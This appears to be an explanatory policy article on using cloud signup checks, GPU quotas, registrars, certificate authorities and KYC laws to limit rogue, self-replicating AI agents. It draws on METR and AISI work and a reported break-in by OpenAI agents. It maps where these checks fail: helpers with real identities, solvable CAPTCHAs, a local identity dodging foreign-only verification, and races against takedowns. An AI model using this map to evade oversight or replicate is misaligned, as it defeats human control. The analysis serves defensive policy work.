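# Domain registrars, certificate authorities and cloud signup as controls on autonomous AI agents

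## What an autonomous agent would need to obtain, and who sells it

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with software tools and little human direction. It can write and run programs, browse websites, send email or rent a server. Companies own most of what it uses. Cloud providers rent out computers, registrars sell web addresses, and certificate authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to confirm a site's identity. These companies already refuse or cut off some customers, usually over fraud, spam or unpaid bills, and some AI researchers have proposed using the same controls on agents that nobody is in charge of.

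A rogue agent is an autonomous agent acting without the permission or control of any person or organisation. An agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. An agent can self-replicate because its owner asked it to, and a rogue agent might stay on one server and never copy itself. A chokepoint is a supplier or step that an agent must get past, where somebody can check or refuse it. The most familiar check is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a business establishes who its customer is.

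### Where the concern came from

In July 2023 the non-profit METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed a threat model under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, according to the history in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The METR team, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, listed four things that an AI system would have to do by itself:

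- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into extra computing capacity
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another

Weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and whoever holds the file can run the model. Scaffolding is the ordinary program around the model that passes it instructions and carries out the actions it chooses. Half of the items on the list are bought and sold, which is why sellers are relevant.

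METR deliberately did not require an agent to be able to steal its own weights or break out of its developer's systems to meet the definition, because the weights might leak or a thief might take them. A check at a cloud provider is useful in the same way, since it applies however the model left its developer's control.

The agents of 2023 were far below the threshold. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and tested them on 12 tasks, of which the agents completed only the easiest. The team supplied working account credentials for most tasks because the agents often failed to open accounts with web services such as email providers. In a phishing exercise against a student who had consented, one agent tried to sign up with two web hosts. A security check deterred it at the first, and at the second it got stuck in a loop, clicking the wrong element on the page. This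 is an early but weak example of a signup check stopping an AI agent, since the same agent also failed to operate the second host's web form.

The idea then moved into safety policy. Past versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed autonomous replication as a capability to track, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built tests for it. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines self-replication more narrowly, counting only copies that a model makes without an explicit prompt to do so. AISI splits the process into obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying onto it and persisting there. The test tasks include passing KYC checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Scores have risen steeply since 2023,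 but AISI warns that the tasks are simplified versions of real-world ones.

Less has happened outside the laboratory. AI systems have broken into other people's computers and out of their own containment, but Sourbut, writing in October 2026 in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, still calls full escape hypothetical. A rogue agent that keeps itself running on rented servers is therefore a forecast, and any estimate of how well suppliers could stop one relies on tests and on experience with human criminals.

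### Who stands behind the agent

Checks on customers look for a person or a company, so a great deal depends on whether the agent has one.

An agent may buy services with its owner's consent. A March 2026 essay, *Personality Self-Replicators*, gives a harmless example in which Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server, and it does so with her cloud login while she sleeps. Any identity check has worked, because the provider has Alice's account and payment details and knows whom to contact if the copy misbehaves. This is ordinary business, and a control that blocked it would block many paying customers.

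An agent may also have a willing helper who opens an account for it, or lets it use their name, without supervising what it does afterwards. The essay suggests that helpers might be persuaded, paid or driven by misguided ideology. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds profit and open-ended experiment, since some developers may want to release an agent to see what becomes of it. Such a helper will pass an identity check because their documents are real. The check can still deter some helpers and give investigators a name, but Qu and colleagues doubt that legal risk would deter people who act from ideology or malice.

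A rogue agent without any helper has no legal identity to present, so it cannot honestly pass a check that asks who it is. Qu and colleagues note that the law does not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, and that courts look instead to developers, deployers and operators. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds no technical legal infrastructure that assigns liability between agents and the people behind them in real time and at the scale at which agents now operate. Identity checks should work best against a rogue agent with no helper, provided that the seller carries one out and the agent cannot impersonate someone else.

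The boundaries can also shift over time. Alice may lose interest in her agent, or stop checking what it does, while her account stays open and her card is still charged. The provider sees no difference when she stops being in control, and no check at signup can catch the change because the signup was genuine.

### Carrying the model or renting it

When a weights-carrying agent copies itself, it copies the model too. A scaffold-only agent copies only its program and instructions. It rents the model from an AI company, sending each request over the internet and acting on the reply.

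*Personality Self-Replicators* puts the text files that define one popular kind of agent at about 50 kilobytes. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte, roughly 20 million times as much. A scaffold-only agent can copy its files in about a second and run them on a very small server.

An agent needs powerful hardware to run its weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an openly published model of 122 billion parameters ran on two H100s, graphics processors (GPUs) built for data centres, and models of around 30 billion parameters ran on a single A100, from the previous generation. The most capable models may need specialised infrastructure on a much larger scale. Small models may not need a data centre at all. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026)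 think that small models could be months away from spreading across household devices, without an account with any provider.

The two kinds of agent are hard to stop for nearly opposite reasons. A weights-carrying agent usually has to find GPUs, which fewer companies rent out, but once it has them, no AI company can switch off its model. A scaffold-only agent can run almost anywhere and is hard to notice, since it looks to its host like any other web application that calls a language model. But everything it does depends on an account with an AI company, which handles every request and can close the account. The essay is cautious about how effective closing accounts would be, because an agent can move to another company's model, and as openly published models improve, more of them will be good enough to run it.

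### The shopping list

Qu and colleagues write that for an agent to support itself financially, its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, must at least equal the sum of five costs: running the model, outside tools, cloud computing and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. Domains and certificates are not among these costs, and an agent can run, earn and copy itself without them.

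| Need | Usual supplier | Weights-carrying agent | Scaffold-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Cloud provider | Essential; GPUs for all but small models | Essential; a small server will do |
| Access to a model | AI company | Carries its own | Essential |
| Money | Banks, card companies, other payment services | Essential once free or borrowed resources run out | The same, with model fees on top |
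| Communication | Network, email and telephone companies | Internet connection essential; email or phone often a condition of signup | The same |
| Domain name | Registrar | Optional | Optional |
| Certificate | Certificate authority | Optional | Optional |

Cloud providers own or lease data centres and rent out their capacity. Their most relevant service here is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent computing, storage or networking and run software of their choice on it. A customer opens an account, adds a way to pay, and can then start and stop servers by sending commands, without any staff involvement.

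A registrar sells a domain name to the customer and records the sale with a registry, which runs the database for an ending such as .com. Either one can stop the name from working. A certificate authority (CA) issues the certificates browsers use to confirm a site's identity and encrypt traffic. If a site has no valid certificate, browsers warn visitors away. For the most common certificates, the CA does only domain validation, which checks that the applicant controls the domain but not who the applicant is.

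An agent that only sends requests out, to a model or a payment service, doesn't need a domain name, because computers find each other by numerical address. A domain becomes useful when strangers have to reach the agent or trust its messages, as with an online shop, a company-looking email address or a fake login page like the one in METR's phishing exercise. Registrars and certificate authorities are therefore better placed to interfere with how an agent earns money or deceives people than with how it copies itself. Cloud providers, and AI companies in the scaffold-only case, have more influence over whether it keeps running.

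### Judging a chokepoint

Supplier controls probably can't prevent rogue agents from existing, since an agent refused by one supplier can go to another. Qu and colleagues write that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". But prevalence matters a good deal when the fear is of a growing population, so a control that keeps rogue agents few, poor and short-lived is still useful. How useful it is depends on the answers to five questions, which apply equally to a cloud provider, a registrar, a payment company or a CA.

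1. **Must the agent pass it?** Computing is unavoidable, though renting it is not the only way to get it. A domain is avoidable for many purposes, so even a perfect check at every registrar would leave many agents untouched.
2. **Do all suppliers apply it?** An agent needs only one seller that will serve it. A strict check at the largest companies may just move the business elsewhere, unless the laxer sellers lack something the agent needs, such as enough GPUs.
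3. **Can it tell an agent from an ordinary customer?** A check may establish that a real person opened the account and still miss who, or what, is using it. Tightening the check has a price, because owners now send agents to buy things for perfectly good reasons.
4. **Can the supplier withdraw access later?** A server stops when its host shuts it down, whereas a copy of the weights that has already left for another machine is beyond the host's reach. Qu and colleagues describe an intermediate stage at which an agent has money of its own but still depends on one host or one identity-checked account. Closing that account disables the agent, whatever its balance.
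5. **How fast?** Once an agent can open new accounts and move its files between them, the loss of any single server stops mattering much, and the outcome becomes a race.

Qu and colleagues express that race as an inequality, in which a family of copies persists if new copies start faster than existing ones are taken down. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy starts one new copy every seven days on average. If suppliers take ten days on average to find and close an account, each copy leaves about 1.4 successors and the population grows. If they take four days, each leaves about 0.6 and the population dies out. Refusals at signup slow the creation of copies and account closures speed up their removal, so a signup check that misses some agents and a fairly quick abuse team might together end a population that neither could end alone.

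## How cloud providers screen new customers

The three largest cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, all let customers sign up through a web form and start machines, usually within minutes. The signup checks are mostly meant to stop people who use stolen cards, leave without paying, or claim the same free trial repeatedly. Providers had in mind simple bots that fill in forms in bulk, not agents that can use an account once they have it.

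### From the first form to a working account

In the traditional signup at AWS, the customer enters an email address and a password, chooses a personal or business account, gives contact details and accepts the customer agreement. The customer then adds a payment method and a billing address. AWS confirms a phone number with a code and sometimes shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The account usually works within minutes, though activation can take up to 24 hours.

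Confirming an email address shows that the applicant can read mail sent there. This stops typing errors and the crudest fake signups, and it gives the provider somewhere to send bills and warnings. It reveals very little about who reads the mail. AWS even advises companies to register with a shared mailing-list address instead of an employee's own, so that they keep access when staff leave.

The phone code is harder to pass when opening many accounts. The applicant needs a working number during signup, and AWS warns that a number already tied to another account may fail, so somebody opening many accounts may need many numbers. But the code only shows that whoever is signing up can read a message or answer a call. Honest customers also fail this check, for instance because of a poor signal, so AWS support staff can help them activate an account manually.

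The CAPTCHA is the only signup step meant to distinguish a person from a program directly. It was designed to prevent bulk signups and does not verify the applicant's identity. A person can also solve the puzzle and then hand the account to an agent. CAPTCHAs rely on tasks that are easy for people and hard for software, and AI models that can read images have left far fewer such tasks.

The payment card check does more than the other signup steps to link an account to a real person. Microsoft requires a credit card or a non-prepaid debit card, and may place a temporary one-dollar hold on it to check that it works. Google Cloud places a similar hold and, in some countries, also asks customers to verify a bank account. If the hold succeeds, the provider has a working card and a billing address on file. Banks generally have to identify their customers, so the cloud provider benefits from the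 bank's identity check. Prepaid cards would weaken the link to a real person, which is probably why Microsoft excludes them.

A hold on a payment card does not show that the cardholder is the one signing up. The card may be stolen but not yet reported, or the owner's AI agent may have entered the number. Microsoft still says that it uses the phone number and card to check that account holders are "real people and not bots". In 2024, Google Cloud also said that it asked for a card partly to tell people from robots, but the purposes it now lists are only verifying identity, reducing fraud and creating the account.

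AWS has since stopped requiring a card from most new customers. Under the signup process it launched in October 2026, they use an existing login, such as Google or GitHub, and AWS asks for a payment method only "in some cases". In effect, AWS relies on whatever checks the other company made. In return, it limits what the account can cost. A new customer gets $100 of credit and can earn another $100 by trying out services. AWS suspends the account when the credit runs out or six months pass, unless the customer moves to a paid plan.

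| | AWS, new signup | Azure free account | Google Cloud free trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card or other payment method | Not for most new customers | Required | Required |
| Free credit | Up to $200 | $200 | $300 |
| Time to use it | 6 months | 30 days | 90 days |
| Repeat customers | Not eligible | One free account each | Not eligible |

AWS gives people taking its training workshops free sandbox accounts that last eight hours, after which an automatic cleanup removes whatever they built (InfoQ, 2026). Participants need no personal AWS account, but at first they could create only one sandbox a week. In November 2026, AWS also began letting American customers buy some products on its marketplace with a card and no AWS account (Haranas, *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software*, 2026). AWS, at least, is asking for less at signup and relying more on limits afterwards.

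### Fraud scoring

Providers usually also run a fraud check that the customer never sees. It combines many weak clues about a signup into one estimate of how likely it is to be fraudulent. A typical system checks whether the card's country matches the billing address and the location of the network connection, how many other accounts share the same phone number or device, and how fast the applicant filled in the form. It then compares the pattern with past signups known to be legitimate or fraudulent. The provider approves low-risk applicants without further checks. It may ask the others for more evidence, refer them to staff or turn them away.

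Cloud providers keep their scoring rules private because publishing them would help the people they are trying to catch, but customers can see some of the effects. If AWS asks only some people for a payment method, it must have a way of choosing them. AWS also tells customers whose activation is late to check for emails requesting more information, and Google warns that it may limit access to products during a trial to prevent abuse.

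A fraud score can only measure how much a signup resembles earlier ones. Past fraudsters opened accounts in bulk, often with stolen cards and mismatched addresses, and a rogue agent that did the same might trigger the same checks even if the provider had never considered AI. An account that a willing helper opens for an agent, using the helper's own card and home address, looks like any other new customer's. The score also flags some honest people, so a provider that sets the threshold too strictly loses business.

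### Quotas, and why new accounts get few AI chips

An account that has passed every check still cannot rent very much, because quotas limit how much of a resource it can use at once. AWS counts rented machines in virtual processors (vCPUs) and sets a separate quota for each family of machines in each region (a geographical group of data centres).

AWS's default quotas are low. In the edition for its separate European cloud, AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* gives five vCPUs for standard machines and zero for every family built around AI chips, whether GPUs or Amazon's own designs. AWS says new and little-used accounts may get less than the default. A customer with a quota of zero cannot run even the small GPU machine in the worked example in AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*, which counts as four vCPUs. A customer with a quota of eight can run two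 of these machines and must request a quota of twelve to run a third.

Google Cloud customers need a quota for each type of GPU in each region where they use it. New accounts also have a global quota covering all GPU types and regions, and customers can start only as many GPUs as the smaller remaining quota allows. Free-trial customers cannot add GPUs or request a higher quota, and the trial terms limit them to eight processor cores at a time. Microsoft's *Azure free account terms & conditions* similarly requires customers to upgrade to a pay-as-you-go account before Microsoft will raise any quota.

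AWS raises quotas automatically based on use, and Google may do so too, which favours customers with a history. Customers who need an increase sooner have to request it. AWS asks them to choose a region and a number, and sometimes to describe the intended use. It approves small increases automatically and sends larger ones to support staff, who can approve, refuse or partly grant them. An increase can take a couple of days to arrive. For many self-service customers, a quota request is the first time anyone at the provider has asked what the machines are for, though the answer is useful only to the extent that staff can check it.

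User complaints give some idea of how tight the limits can be. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, a post on a Google developer forum, an independent contractor with a long billing history reported automatic refusals of requests for even the cheapest GPU. Google's sales staff then said they could do nothing for a personal project outside an organisation. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, another customer wanted one GPU to train a Korean speech model, but the request form required a value "between 0 and 0". These two complaints are weak evidence of how often Google refuses, because people who get GPUs without trouble don't post about it, but they show that an active billing account is not always enough.

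Google says it sets quotas partly to protect its other customers from sudden spikes in use. Another reason is probably the risk of unpaid bills, since a customer can run up a large bill on an expensive machine before the provider discovers that the card is bad. AI chips are also scarce, and even a customer with enough quota may find none available.

Quotas may be the most useful part of signup against a rogue agent that carries its own model weights, although none of these checks were designed with rogue agents in mind. The 122-billion-parameter model in the self-replication tests ran on two data-centre GPUs, and an account with a GPU quota of zero cannot start a machine with even one. A GPU quota of zero also holds up better than the other checks when somebody opens accounts in bulk, because extra accounts add no GPUs. By contrast, a thousand accounts with a quota of five vCPUs each can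 use 5,000 in total.

A scaffold-only agent loses almost nothing, because it needs only a small server. AWS's new free accounts include both rented machines and Bedrock, a service for renting AI models.

### Contract customers, resellers and smaller hosts

Large customers usually have a contract. According to *Compare sign-up options*, AWS offers enterprise agreements and billing on agreed payment terms only to customers who take its "advanced" signup route. A provider that invoices customers after they use its machines is giving credit, so it has good reason to check that the company exists and can pay. Someone at the company also has to sign the contract. An agent with no person behind it would struggle to meet these requirements.

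However, the identity on the contract is the company's. When someone starts a machine under a corporate account, the provider may not know which employee did it, or whether an employee's agent did. Corporate accounts also tend to have much higher quotas, so an agent that a company set up and then forgot could have access to far more computing power than one that has to start with a new account.

A reseller rents capacity from a large provider and sells it to its own customers. The large provider can screen the reseller, but it may have to trust the reseller to screen those customers. Buying computing through a reseller is normal, and the contractor on Google's forum mentioned a partner firm as one possible route to a GPU. Smaller hosts run their own machines and set their own screening rules. Some know their customers personally, while others have no fraud team and ask for little beyond payment.

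A large provider can vary its signup checks by country. In 2024, AWS required customers of its Indian company to give their card's security code and, depending on their bank, a one-time password. AWS still mentions additional verification for some India-based accounts in its current instructions. This flexibility would matter if only some governments required providers to identify customers.

### Free-trial abuse before capable agents

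In 2022 a group of cryptocurrency miners used automated signups to get computing through free trials and other free allowances, because mining often earns less than the normal price of the computing it uses. The security company Sysdig exposed the operation that October and named it PurpleUrchin, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Freejacking Campaign By PurpleUrchin Bypasses Captchas*.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found that the group had created more than 130,000 accounts on several cloud platforms, though many of them may not have lasted long. At its peak in November 2022, a month after Sysdig made the operation public, the group was opening three to five accounts a minute on GitHub, a site where programmers store and test code. Some of the automated signups got past CAPTCHAs, and the group left unpaid balances on some of the platforms.

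The cloud platform Heroku announced in August 2022 that it would end its free plans, citing fraud and abuse, and did so that November. Other providers have kept free trials but made them less useful to cryptocurrency miners. Microsoft and Google both forbid mining on free accounts, and Google also blocks trial users from using GPUs, which are some of the most valuable hardware for mining.

Signup checks raise the cost of abuse more than they prevent it. The average cost of a working account is the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If an attempt costs $1 and one in five succeeds, for example, a working account costs $5. A cryptocurrency miner who can get only $3 out of an account before it closes will lose money, even though signing up is still possible. The provider can make abuse unprofitable by making attempts more expensive, catching more of them, or using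 small credits and low quotas to make each account worth less.

A rogue agent would face the same prices but might value an account differently. It might pay $5 for an account worth $3 to a miner if the account kept it running, and it might need only one, while the miner needs thousands. Failed signups would still use up its money, and they are among the costs that Qu and colleagues say a self-supporting agent has to cover. If each copy needs its own account, the agent pays again each time it copies itself. An agent that carries its own model weights may also have to wait days for a GPU quota, and might not get one.

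## Laws that would make cloud providers identify customers

In the United States, AWS, Microsoft and Google mostly choose their own signup checks. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud providers, at a minimum, to ask all customers who they are and verify the answers of foreign customers. India and China already impose similar duties. The people who wrote these rules had human customers in mind, mainly hackers and fraudsters.

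### The American proposal of January 2024

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, directing the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud infrastructure (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not have recorded who the customer was. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the planned checks to foreign resellers and added a planned requirement to report large AI training runs.

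The draft rule that came out of both orders is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Under its draft, every American IaaS provider would have to write and follow a customer identification programme, which sets out how it collects customers' details, verifies them and keeps records. The provider would have to collect at least the following from every customer:

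- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet (IP) addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account

Many providers already collect most of this information. Verification would be the bigger change. The provider would have to form a reasonable belief about each foreign customer's true identity, using documents, other evidence or both. Each provider could choose a method that suits its services and risks. The Bureau left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

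If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners. The draft defines these as individuals who own or control at least 25 percent of the company or exercise "substantial control" over it.

| Customer | Provider collects details | Provider verifies identity |
|---|---|---|
| American, with no foreign beneficial owner | Yes | No |
| American company with a foreign beneficial owner | Yes | Yes, for the foreign owner |
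| Foreign person or company | Yes | Yes |

A provider would need a written policy for customers it could not verify. It could refuse the account, or allow some use under extra monitoring while it kept trying to verify the customer, and it would have to decide when to close the account. It would keep its records for two years after the account closed or was last used. Every year it would certify to the Department that it had updated its programme, and report how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. Breaking the rule could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

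The draft counts free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their visitors) as IaaS, but not domain registration. Including trials matters more now than it did in 2024, because AWS has since stopped asking most new customers for a payment method. A rule requiring every provider to record how each customer pays would probably force AWS to reconsider that change.

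An American reseller would have the same duties as a provider, though it could adopt the customer identification programme of the company whose capacity it sells. An American provider could work only with foreign resellers that ran their own programmes, and would have to drop a reseller within 30 days if evidence showed it was not doing so. These rules would solve much of the problem of large providers trusting resellers to screen customers. However, the foreign subsidiaries of American providers would not count as American providers.

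A provider could apply to exempt itself, one type of account or a particular foreign reseller. It would have to show that it followed good security practice for deterring abuse. An exempt provider that was good at spotting suspicious behaviour could work quite well against rogue agents, since spotting such behaviour does not depend on knowing who the customer is. The draft did not settle which practices would qualify, and the Bureau asked the public for suggestions.

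The Secretary could also restrict or ban accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious use, or for customers in an entire foreign jurisdiction. Providers would have to report to the Department when they knew, or deliberately ignored signs, that a foreign person was using their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

### Where the proposal stands

The public had until April 29, 2024 to comment. The Bureau expected to give companies a year to comply once it published a final rule, but it does not appear to have published one. In January 2026, a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have directed the Secretary of Commerce to act on customer checks, which suggests its sponsor did not think adequate checks were in force.

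The legal basis has also shrunk. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The training reports and the specific instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers both rested on that order. The revocation did not affect Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued in his first term, so a future administration could probably still use that order to require the basic identity checks without asking Congress.

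### How an AI agent would fare under the draft

Executive Order 13984 defines a person as "an individual or entity", and the draft defines an individual as a natural person. An AI agent is neither an individual nor an entity. A foreign customer is any customer who is not a United States person. A literal reading might make an agent foreign wherever it ran, but a provider would more likely look at the person or company named on the form.

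A rogue agent without a helper could not pass an identity check honestly, so it would have to use someone else's details or invent some. The outcome would then depend largely on whether those details look American.

Under the draft, a provider would have to verify an applicant's identity only if the applicant was foreign, and it would decide that mostly from details the applicant supplied. If those details indicated an American, the provider would record them and could stop there. This is probably the draft's biggest gap as a control on agents. The gap exists because the order was meant to catch foreign hackers, whereas an agent has no nationality and no particular reason to present itself as foreign. The Bureau did ask for comments on whether the required data would let providers tell foreign customers from others.

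Company accounts raise a different difficulty, because the provider must look for individuals with substantial control, and an AI agent is not an individual. If an agent made every decision for a small firm whose only shareholder had lost interest, the provider would correctly record the shareholder but would not learn that the agent was running the servers.

The draft would not stop someone from willingly helping an agent, but cloud providers would have to keep that person's name on file for at least two years. Investigators could also use these records to find an owner who had lost track of an agent.

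If a provider lets customers in while it checks them, a copy of a self-copying agent can run until it fails the check, and may have moved elsewhere by then. The draft covers rented computers but probably not services that only answer requests to an AI model, because their customers cannot install software of their choice. A scaffold-only agent would therefore face the check when renting its server but probably not when renting its model, although the model is harder to replace.

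The draft's main strength is that it would cover small American hosts that now ask for little beyond payment, as well as the three largest providers. An agent refused by one company would have fewer easy alternatives, at least while it claimed to be foreign and used only American companies.

### The dispute over cost, privacy and effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the press release for the draft rule, defended the rule by noting that other industries already have KYC requirements. Banks are one example. Critics included the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade association for hosting and domain companies, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Many of their concerns had come up in 2021, when the Commerce Department received 21 comments on an early outline.

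Most of those who commented in 2021 worried about cost. The Bureau estimated that the draft would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The low figure counts only the main providers, and the high figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably do not sell cloud services. About 99 percent of these resellers belong to firms with 500 or fewer employees. A small host may have nobody to do the compliance work, whereas a large provider can spread the cost of a compliance team over millions of accounts.

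The Bureau answered that small hosts could design simpler checks, resellers could use a larger company's programme, and many firms already collected most of the data. This is a fair answer on collecting data but a weaker one on verifying it, which many small hosts do not do. The exemption might not help them much either, since a company must already have a good security programme before it can apply.

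The draft would require every provider to keep a file on every customer, including the Americans whose identity it did not have to verify. Such files are attractive to thieves, and some people, such as journalists and dissidents, have good reasons not to give a host their name. Commenters also wanted the rule to be consistent with European and Californian privacy law. The Bureau replied that only staff who needed the records could see them, that providers would have to store them securely, and that no one would have to hand over a national identification number. It also asked whether providers should delete data on accounts that turned out to be purely American. These limits reduce the harm from a leak, but people who need anonymity would still not have it.

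Several commenters warned that the power to restrict whole jurisdictions would drive foreign customers to providers based in other countries. The Bureau responded that the Secretary would have to consider the competitive harm to American providers before using that power. An identity check could also drive customers away, on a smaller scale. This objection is stronger for scaffold-only agents than for ordinary businesses, which may stay with a provider because moving is expensive or because they need its other services.

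The last objection is that the people the rule was meant to stop would get past it. Some commenters said in 2021 that malicious hackers were savvy enough to avoid identity checks. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) asked the administration to explain in detail how the rules would stop Chinese and other attackers before changing how the cloud works. It gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that studies each target at length and works continually to stay inside its systems. Such a group can presumably also produce a convincing customer record.

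The Bureau argued that identity records would make it harder for attackers to move between servers and easier for investigators to follow them. That could justify identity checks even if some attackers pass them. Volt Typhoon has a government behind it and plenty of real people to sign forms, which a rogue agent without a human helper would lack. Identity checks may therefore work better on such an agent than on the hackers the Bureau had in mind.

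### Checks only for large amounts of computing

Some researchers would limit KYC to customers who use a great deal of computing, which would spare most small businesses and hobbyists. The best-known proposal is Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted providers to identify customers above a threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The threshold would change over time so that it kept covering the developers of the most advanced models and few others. They also argued that renting out computing is easier to control than selling chips, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

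Executive Order 14110 used a similar idea for its training reports. Until the Department set its own conditions, the order covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a very large cluster of machines in one data centre.

A small agent would use far less computing power than this. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the number format common in AI training. Two H100s ran the largest model mentioned earlier from the self-replication tests. At full speed, they would take about 1,600 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The agent would also be running a model that somebody else had trained, rather than training one itself.

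A large population of agents could also escape notice. Ten thousand copies with two GPUs each would use 20,000 GPUs, more than many AI companies have, yet each account would look small. The provider would see the total only if it realised the accounts were connected, and the total would be even harder to work out if the copies were spread over several providers.

Governments could set the threshold much lower, for example by requiring an identity check before a customer rents their first data-centre GPU. The large providers already make many new customers request a quota at that point, so they could add the check to that step. It would catch some agents that carry their own model weights, but it would also burden students and start-ups who want a single chip. It would miss all agents that run only a scaffold. A threshold low enough to catch those would have to include the cheapest servers,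 so it would cover almost everyone who rents a server.

### Rules already in force in India and China

In April 2022 India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud providers, sellers of virtual servers and virtual private network (VPN) companies to keep validated names, addresses and contact numbers for their customers. They must also record the customer's stated reason for using the service, the ownership of the business and the IP addresses involved, and keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. After complaints about the deadline, CERT-In gave these companies until September 2022 to start validating customers' details.

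The Indian order covers domestic customers as well as foreign ones, so an agent cannot avoid the check by presenting a local identity, as it might under the American draft. The order is also unusual in requiring providers to ask why a customer wants the service. An agent can easily make up an answer, but the provider could later compare that answer with how the account is used.

The clearest known effect was that ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark, three large VPN companies that promise not to record what their customers do, removed their physical servers from India in 2022. Some continued to offer Indian IP addresses from servers in other countries. This supports the warning that business will move abroad, though ordinary cloud providers have less reason to leave than VPN companies, which sell privacy. The departures provide very little evidence about whether criminals found it harder to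 rent Indian servers.

China goes further. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires providers of internet access, telephone service and domain registration to obtain customers' real identities and to refuse service to anyone who won't give them. The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, applies the same requirement to cloud services and server hosting. Real-name rules for phone numbers support these checks, since people often need a phone number to sign up for other services.

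An agent with no human identity would find fewer gaps in this system than in the American one. But the same 2022 law also bans people from illegally selling, renting or lending their phone cards, bank accounts and internet accounts, probably because real-name registration had not stopped people from using accounts in somebody else's name. China's experience suggests that a broad identity system makes anonymous accounts scarcer and creates demand for borrowed ones. It also gives the state a record of who uses which online service, which many other countries would not want even if it helped them control AI agents.

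### The Cloud Security Act and other American bills

Congress has concentrated on China's access to American AI chips. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat cloud computing services as exports, so a foreign customer may be able to rent a chip that it could not legally buy. The bill would let the Bureau regulate such remote access with licences and penalties. Providers would then have a strong reason to identify customers who rent restricted chips, but not those who rent ordinary servers.

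Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, sponsored the draft KYC bill from the same month. It also had a narrower target than the 2024 rule, and was meant to reveal whether certain foreign entities were using American data centres to train AI models.

By the summer Gottheimer was sponsoring a milder measure with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's committee on China. The *Cloud Security Act* (2026) was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 30, 2026, and went first to the Judiciary Committee. U.S. law generally forbids cloud companies from giving customers' content or records to the government without legal process. The bill would add exceptions for suspected misuse by customers associated with U.S. adversaries.

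The bill's sponsors describe it inconsistently. The press release from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), presents the reporting as voluntary but quotes Moolenaar as saying that the bill "will require" companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities. The bill's official title mentions only exceptions for notifying the government, which fits the voluntary description much better.

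The Act would therefore let a provider report suspicious activity it had already noticed without legal risk, but would not require providers to look for it. It would also do little about most rogue agents, because the new exceptions would apply only if the provider could connect the customer to a foreign adversary. Existing law already lets providers disclose records in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, or to protect their own rights and property. A quiet agent that paid its bills would probably not meet either condition. The provider could still close the account, but it would have to be careful about what it told the government.

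### The Senate hearing on rogue AI

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The main example was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The proposals reporters described from the hearing concerned AI developers and the people who deploy agents, and included no new duties for companies that rent out servers.

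In Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, METR president Chris Painter describes about 10,000 agents that OpenAI had started for a cybersecurity test, roughly 700 of which took part in the break-in. Nobody needed an identity check to learn whose agents they were. The senators asked whether OpenAI should pay for the damage.

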